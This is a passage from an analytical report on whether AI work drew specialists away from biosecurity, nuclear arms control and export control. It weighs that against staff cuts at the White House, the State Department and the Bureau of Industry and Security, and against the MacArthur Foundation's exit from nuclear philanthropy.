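Biosecurity policy work was also late. President Trump had ordered officials to produce a new version of the policy on screening buyers of synthetic DNA by August 2025, but they still had not done so a year later. They missed deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidance on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and released a policy only in summer 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the guidance was late because the people responsible for it kept changing.

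A White House official called the earlier screening policy inadequate even though staff had worked on it, and said the administration had been developing its own policy for over a year. Disagreement over what the new rules should require could also have caused some of the delay. Even so, the White House fits the definition of drain better than any other part of biosecurity, because its staff left, few people replaced them and important work was late. There is no sign that AI companies caused the drain.

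Such cuts also long predate the current interest in AI. President Clinton's National Security Council had a biodefence specialist, but the Bush administration abolished the post (Government Executive, 2018). Officials built a new team after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Obama administration split the work between two other teams and later gave it its own directorate, which the first Trump administration closed in 2018. In January 2021 the Biden team asked Beth Cameron to rebuild it, and she left the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, to do so, so biosecurity organisations evidently lose staff to each other as well as to AI.

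Because of this history, the Atlantic Council warns in *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* against treating every reorganisation as a sign that the country is less prepared. Moving pandemic work into the National Security Council could have helped, because the rest of biodefence was already there. But the Atlantic Council agrees that the staff cuts left too few officials to handle a biological emergency, and recommends hiring more.

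The cuts went well beyond the White House. BioSpace reported that the health department dismissed about 10,000 employees in the first half of 2025 and that roughly another 10,000 accepted incentives to leave. Most of them did not work on biosecurity, but if only one in a hundred did, the department lost about 200 biosecurity staff, more than the entire field employs under the worst-case estimate.

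### Where the White House staff went

The former officials with public biographies mostly stayed in health security. In February 2025, about five weeks after the change of president, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) announced that Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office, had become an adviser (CSIS 2025). He later joined RAND as a senior fellow in biopreparedness (Council on Competitiveness, *Maj. Gen. (Ret.) Paul Friedrichs*). CSIS also lists a report on protecting Americans from biological threats that he and three colleagues published in February 2026.

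Stephanie Psaki, who had coordinated global health security for President Biden, went to Brown University's School of Public Health and became an adviser at the think tank CSIS, which announced her role in April 2025 (CSIS, 2025). David Relman, the microbiologist who tested a chatbot for an AI company, was already a senior fellow at Stanford when he joined the pandemic office (CISAC's *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness*). He is now a professor at Stanford.

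None of the three took a job at an AI company, though RAND also works on AI, so Friedrichs may spend some of his time on it. The three are only a tenth of a team of 30, and senior people with university connections have the most choice about where to go. A junior analyst who lost a White House post in 2025 and now tests models for an AI company might not appear in any announcement.

Concern about AI may be helping to restore government biosecurity posts. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting on biological defence in July 2025, and a year later it was briefing the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks. The White House was also starting a new initiative with a senior health official, according to a Politico report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Ebola outbreak in Congo was another reason to appoint people in 2026.

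### Pull, push or diversion?

In worst-case biosecurity, diversion is the most likely of the three. John, Cotra and Snyder-Beattie all describe capable people who could work on biology but choose AI, and the main funder has more money than it can easily find people to fund. Nobody has published the figures that would settle the question, such as how long biosecurity posts stay open and which jobs the preferred candidates took instead. The lack of ways into the field would cause much the same shortage, and new fellowships should help to distinguish the two causes. If the fellowships fill easily and their graduates stay in biosecurity, the lack of ways in was probably the larger problem.

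There is less evidence that AI pulled established specialists out of the field. Götting moved from clean-air work to model testing, but he remained in biosecurity by most definitions, and the head of the mask project moved in the opposite direction. The available headcounts show no decline between 2025 and 2026, though their definitions differ. The four pillars clearly need more staff, but most of them have always had few.

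The government lost biosecurity specialists because they were pushed out, but some of them could still move into AI. In July 2026, a year after both White House offices emptied, Anthropic advertised in Washington for a *National Security Policy Lead, Biotech*. The job requires a top-level security clearance and at least ten years' policy experience, and pays $295,000 to $345,000. Former White House biosecurity officials are among the few people who could qualify. If one of them took the job, it would look from a list of Anthropic's staff as though the company had lured her away, even though her old post had already disappeared.

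## Did the movement drain nuclear arms control and export control?

Both fields have lost people and money since 2020, but the best-documented losses had causes other than AI. The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the nuclear field almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 the State Department laid off arms control specialists, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began losing about a fifth of its staff. AI may still explain some of the other losses, especially through the choices of people starting their careers, but there is little evidence about those choices.

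### MacArthur's exit

The MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* dates the decision to close its nuclear programme to the end of 2020. The foundation announced the decision in 2021 and spent roughly $30 million on final grants. It closed the programme in 2024, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Nuclear organisations therefore lost this funding gradually, in the same years that AI governance was growing, so it is easy to mistake one for the cause of the other.

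The foundation had hoped to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and eliminate existing stocks. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to achieving this in time. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues had evaluated the programme, which made 228 grants worth $100.8 million, in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020). They credited grantees with some influence, for example on the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina, but found no evidence that the system of nuclear treaties and norms was becoming stable enough for the larger goals. One grantee thought that the foundation's new president and board preferred to spend on climate and social justice.

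Other funders had left before MacArthur. An opinion article in The Hill lists seven, including the Ford, Rockefeller and Hewlett foundations. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon called MacArthur's departure "the latest in a sad progression" and wrote that people like him could not have made a career in arms control without such foundations.

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's philanthropy range from roughly 30% (Gross) to about 45% (reportedly the foundation's own estimate), and 32% is commonly quoted. The 32% figure matches Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), which gives annual averages of about $15 million for MacArthur's grants and about $47 million for the whole field. The field's total varied a great deal from year to year. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for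 nuclear issues*, lists annual totals from the funding database that Toma also used. The table shows what share $15 million would have been in each year.

| Year | Total nuclear philanthropy | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | 33% |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | 21% |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | 18% |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | 30% |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | 45% |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | 55% |

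The three estimates could therefore differ only because they use different years. The 45% figure may also be a share of a smaller total, since it refers to money for civil society groups, mostly American ones. MacArthur's grants also varied from year to year, so the table is only a rough guide. A third is a fair estimate of MacArthur's share over the whole period, but the field probably depended on MacArthur more than that by the time the foundation decided to leave.

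Toma, who had worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Her funding figures suggest a smaller loss. Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million a year, so she expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year including overheads, that sum would pay for about 33 analysts. Losing that many would hurt a field of several hundred people, and it would be far more than the handful of documented moves from nuclear work to AI.

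Toma argues that the totals understate the damage, because MacArthur gave large, flexible grants over several years and supported some organisations that had few other major funders. John Tierney told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the Center had been one of MacArthur's larger beneficiaries. Toma also expected the shortage to make the remaining funders reconsider grants for emerging technologies, including military AI. If so, MacArthur's exit would also have reduced nuclear organisations' work on AI.

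The foundation's final evaluation drew on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Ten core organisations had received money to help them through the transition, and nearly half had found some replacement funding. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, pushed out by limited funding and poor working conditions.

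### Retirements and exit surveys

The most direct evidence on why nuclear specialists leave comes from the American weapons laboratories, plants and security sites, though their staff differ considerably from arms control analysts. About 62,000 people work there, and the Stimson Center reports that about 18% of them could retire. In exit surveys, retirement was the leading reason for leaving the plants and sites. Worries about career progression were a primary or secondary reason everywhere, and pay was a secondary reason at the laboratories.

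Some of the people who wanted faster promotion or more money may have joined AI companies. But annual turnover among the contractors' staff, who make up nearly all the workforce, rose above 10% during the pandemic and then fell back to its earlier level. If AI companies had hired large numbers of them after 2022, turnover should have stayed high. The typical length of service fell from 12 years to eight, but this happened over the five to ten years before 2024, so hiring by AI companies can explain at most the end of the decline.

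Fellowship records also suggest that only a limited number of trainees could have moved into AI. The Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a group of universities and national laboratories, has supported 637 students since 2011. Of these, 48% took nuclear security jobs in government, industry or universities, 15% went to graduate school and 24% went into other industries. Even if everyone in the last group had chosen AI, that would be about 150 people over some 15 years. About 85% of the more than 750 alumni of a separate government fellowship have taken posts connected with national security, some of which could involve AI. Both programmes' totals combine students from many years, so they can't show whether graduates' choices changed after 2022.

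### The State Department layoffs

On 11 July 2025 the State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers. Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025) cites a department notice that nearly 3,000 people would leave, including voluntary departures. Most of them did not work on weapons, but the cuts eliminated some small offices that did.

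Mark Goodman, a scientist who had retired from the State Department that February after 30 years in nuclear policy, described several of its office closures in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025). The department closed the entire office responsible for multilateral disarmament diplomacy in bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. This appears to be the office that the journalist Laura Rozen identified as the Office of Multilateral Nuclear Affairs, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2025). The department also closed the nonproliferation bureau's policy coordination office, which had led efforts to contain nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea.

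Alex Bell, a former State Department official, said the cuts had removed key experts on nuclear testing, verification and ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Senior officials in charge of chemical weapons issues and multilateral nuclear diplomacy also lost their jobs, according to the news story that quotes her, which OAIMA republished.

In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), an anonymous adviser on chemical and biological weapons describes receiving a layoff notice on 11 July. The adviser had a doctorate in physical science and more than eight years at the department, and managed nonproliferation programmes worth over $50 million. A statute required the department to keep the adviser's office, but the department cut virtually all of the working-level federal posts there. Similar offices in the same bureau lost nobody. The account doesn't say where the adviser went next.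 Even if it was an AI company, the layoff would have prompted the move.

Eight members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that September, warning that expertise and trusted relationships are "irreplaceable" in diplomacy. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi, they asked which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had left, how long each had served, and which of those remaining had negotiated with Russia or China. They also asked who would represent the United States at a series of meetings on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and disarmament. They evidently did not know how many specialists the department had lost. They did not ask about the specialists' next jobs, so full answers would not have shown how many went into AI.

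The administration says that the reorganisation improved the work. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary for arms control, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the separate arms control and nonproliferation bureaus had often been at odds, and that merging them had ended this. DiNanno listed five completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, more than 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments for illicit missiles, and a doubling of visa denials to protect sensitive technology. These are real nonproliferation results, but they show less about whether the department still has enough people for disarmament talks or treaty verification, where former officials say the losses were worst.

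Before the layoffs, two former officials also defended the merger in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (Schwartz and Wier, 2025). They thought that having one assistant secretary instead of two would do no harm, and that staff and money would matter much more. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reports that other current and former officials expected the merger to reduce the government's capacity. Kimball describes the merger as part of a decline that began in 1999, when the Clinton administration folded an independent arms control agency into the State Department. Later administrations reorganised the work again in 2005 and 2010.

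AI work gained from the 2025 reorganisation, which put a new Bureau of Emerging Threats under DiNanno. The bureau deals with hostile uses of AI, cyberattacks and threats in space. Overseeing it could leave him less time for arms control, but so could the work on counterterrorism and drug trafficking that Rubio also moved under him. There is no sign that the department cut its verification experts to pay for work on AI.

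### The end of New START

The nuclear field lost a source of training when New START expired on 5 February 2026. Gross considers the treaty's end both a symptom of declining expertise and a cause of further decline. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, so the training had already suffered for three years.

An inspector who moves to AI now does not disrupt New START inspections, because none are taking place. The harm would come later, if the United States and Russia reached a new agreement and could not find enough people who knew how to verify it. Anyone who blames AI for that shortage would have to explain what arms control work the inspector could have done in the meantime.

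DiNanno argues that New START was bound to expire, since its terms allowed only one extension, which President Biden had used in 2021. He also considers it a poor treaty because it omitted Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's entire arsenal. Toma, who wanted much more money for nuclear security, predicted in 2022 that it would end without a successor. But if DiNanno is right about the treaty's faults, a better one would cover more kinds of weapons and perhaps a third country, and would probably need more verification specialists than New START did.

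### Did AI attract people away?

Direct evidence that AI drew specialists away from secure nuclear jobs is much weaker than the evidence that conditions in the nuclear field pushed them out. Gross gives no figures for how much of the nuclear field's money shifted to AI. Of the few nuclear specialists with well-documented careers that now involve AI, none clearly resigned from a funded nuclear post.

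A young specialist's account suggests that a shortage of jobs may matter more. In *The Case for More Fun in the Nuke Field*, Manning (2026), a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that nonproliferation and disarmament organisations are "generally not hiring much these days", and that many teams have only one or two people under 27. Manning also describes isolation and a risk of burnout, made worse by remote work. This is one person's impression, and Manning intends to stay in the field. But if organisations have few junior posts, graduates who choose AI may not be turning down nuclear jobs.

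Institutions can also take up AI without giving up nuclear work, as the Federation of American Scientists and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies did. MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work, but not because of AI. It is harder to tell whether an institution takes up AI because the subject matters to nuclear policy or because donors will pay for it, since either motive could lead to the same workshop on AI in nuclear command and control. The difference would appear in the institution's accounts if an AI grant also paid part of the salaries of analysts who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

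### The Bureau of Industry and Security

Export control shows the clearest signs of drain. Early in 2025, a policy review at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) led to a pause in licensing, and several senior career employees left, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). By August, thousands of applications had stalled, and the bureau had pushed out some experts and lost other staff to buyouts and resignations, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

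A Bloomberg investigation, republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, gives the most detailed account of the departures. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the unit that writes rules and handles licences had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director responsible for semiconductor licences. An office that worked with allies and on controls against Russia had no staff left. The table combines Bloomberg's figures with those in a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

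| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| BIS staff | About 530 in 2024 | 101 fewer by spring 2026 |
| Average time to process a licence application | 38 days in 2023 | 62 days in 2025 |
| Licence applications processed | Nearly 38,000 in 2023 | 30,500 in 2025 |

Warren also writes that the bureau had added no companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, since October 2025, compared with 465 entries in 2023. This is poor evidence of a staff shortage. Warren cites a report that the bureau had refused to add more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks, so someone had evidently identified them.

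The longer waits also have several possible causes. Several people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that earlier heads had rarely weighed in on individual applications. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the lower number of licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. The shutdown began on 1 October 2025, after the 2025 fiscal year had ended, so it can't explain the figure of 30,500 if that covers the fiscal year. Fewer applications could explain much of the fall in licences, but should have made the waits shorter.

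The departures look mostly political. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, say that long-serving officials left or were encouraged to leave, taking their institutional memory with them. The bureau's defender told Bloomberg that many were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. Both accounts suggest that officials left because of conflict with the new leadership rather than for better offers from AI companies.

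Law firms hired some of the people who left the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Matthew Axelrod, who joined Gibson Dunn (*Former Commerce Department Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, Matthew Axelrod*, 2025), and Thea Kendler, who joined Mayer Brown (*Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler*, 2025), were political appointees and would normally have left with President Biden. Aaron Amundson, who had spent nearly two decades in government, now advises clients on export controls and related technical questions, including AI, according to Latham & Watkins' *Former US Commerce Department Bureau of Industry and Security Leader Joins Latham* (2025). Morrison Foerster (2025) and Holland & Knight's *Former Federal Prosecutor and Senior Enforcement Official for U.S. Export Controls* (2025) announced the hiring of two more lawyers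 from the bureau.

Together with the senior officials who went to Covington, Akin and a consultancy, this makes law firms the best-documented destination. It does not show whether more people went to law firms than to AI organisations, because AI organisations have little reason to announce that they have hired a licensing officer. AI may also have drawn officials away indirectly, by making them more valuable to law firms that advise chip companies on the controls, but that would not explain why the bureau pushed people out.

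AI added to the work of those who stayed. They had to vet Nvidia's proposed sales to China and the Middle East while other staff investigated imports for President Trump's tariffs. The bureau received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026 and aimed to add 100 staff by July. But most of the new money was for enforcement, and a new investigator can't immediately replace someone who spent ten years writing semiconductor rules. By mid-2026 the bureau was signalling that it would issue more regulations, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), and writing them would require that experience.

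Timura and Toussaint see some benefit for exporters. New officials may question old assumptions and write simpler rules, and companies have an unusual chance to influence them. Both advise exporters, so they have reason to welcome this. They also warn that simpler rules may cover far more transactions, which could leave fewer licensing officers to handle more applications.

### Could AI work help the older fields?

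Some people in the nuclear field think that working on AI could strengthen their own field. Gross argues that closer work with AI researchers and other outsiders would lead more people to consider nuclear risk, even if few specialise in it. He also thinks nuclear specialists would find more jobs if they could work in neighbouring fields. A specialist who spends three years on AI might return with technical skills that few people in arms control have.

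AI has already brought the field some money. The Future of Life Institute's grant to the Federation of American Scientists was about $1 million a year, a fifth of the annual shortfall that Toma expected after MacArthur left. But the grant paid for work on AI and its links to other dangers, so it could not simply replace funding for research on warheads or test bans. Toma warned funders against favouring new projects over the health of the field, because rebuilding a field from nothing is much harder than maintaining one.

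Governments may also want people who understand both arms control and AI. DiNanno told senators that his staff were trying to create an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention "in the very near term". The convention has no inspectorate, and it is unclear how AI would verify compliance. The system's designers will need to know what evidence other governments would accept, and the State Department has just lost some of that knowledge.

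To test whether AI money helps nuclear organisations, researchers could use their accounts to compare how spending on core nuclear work changed after an AI grant with how it changed at similar organisations without one. If the organisations with AI grants kept more of their nuclear staff, the money probably helped. If their budgets did not fall but their nuclear teams shrank, AI was replacing nuclear work.

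To find out whether skills return to nuclear policy, researchers would have to track people who left it for AI and count how many were back in nuclear posts five years later. They could also look for methods that moved from one field to the other. Engineers working on AI verification are trying to let an inspector confirm a claim about a model without seeing the model. Inspectors under a future warhead treaty would face a similar problem, because they would have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how to build one.
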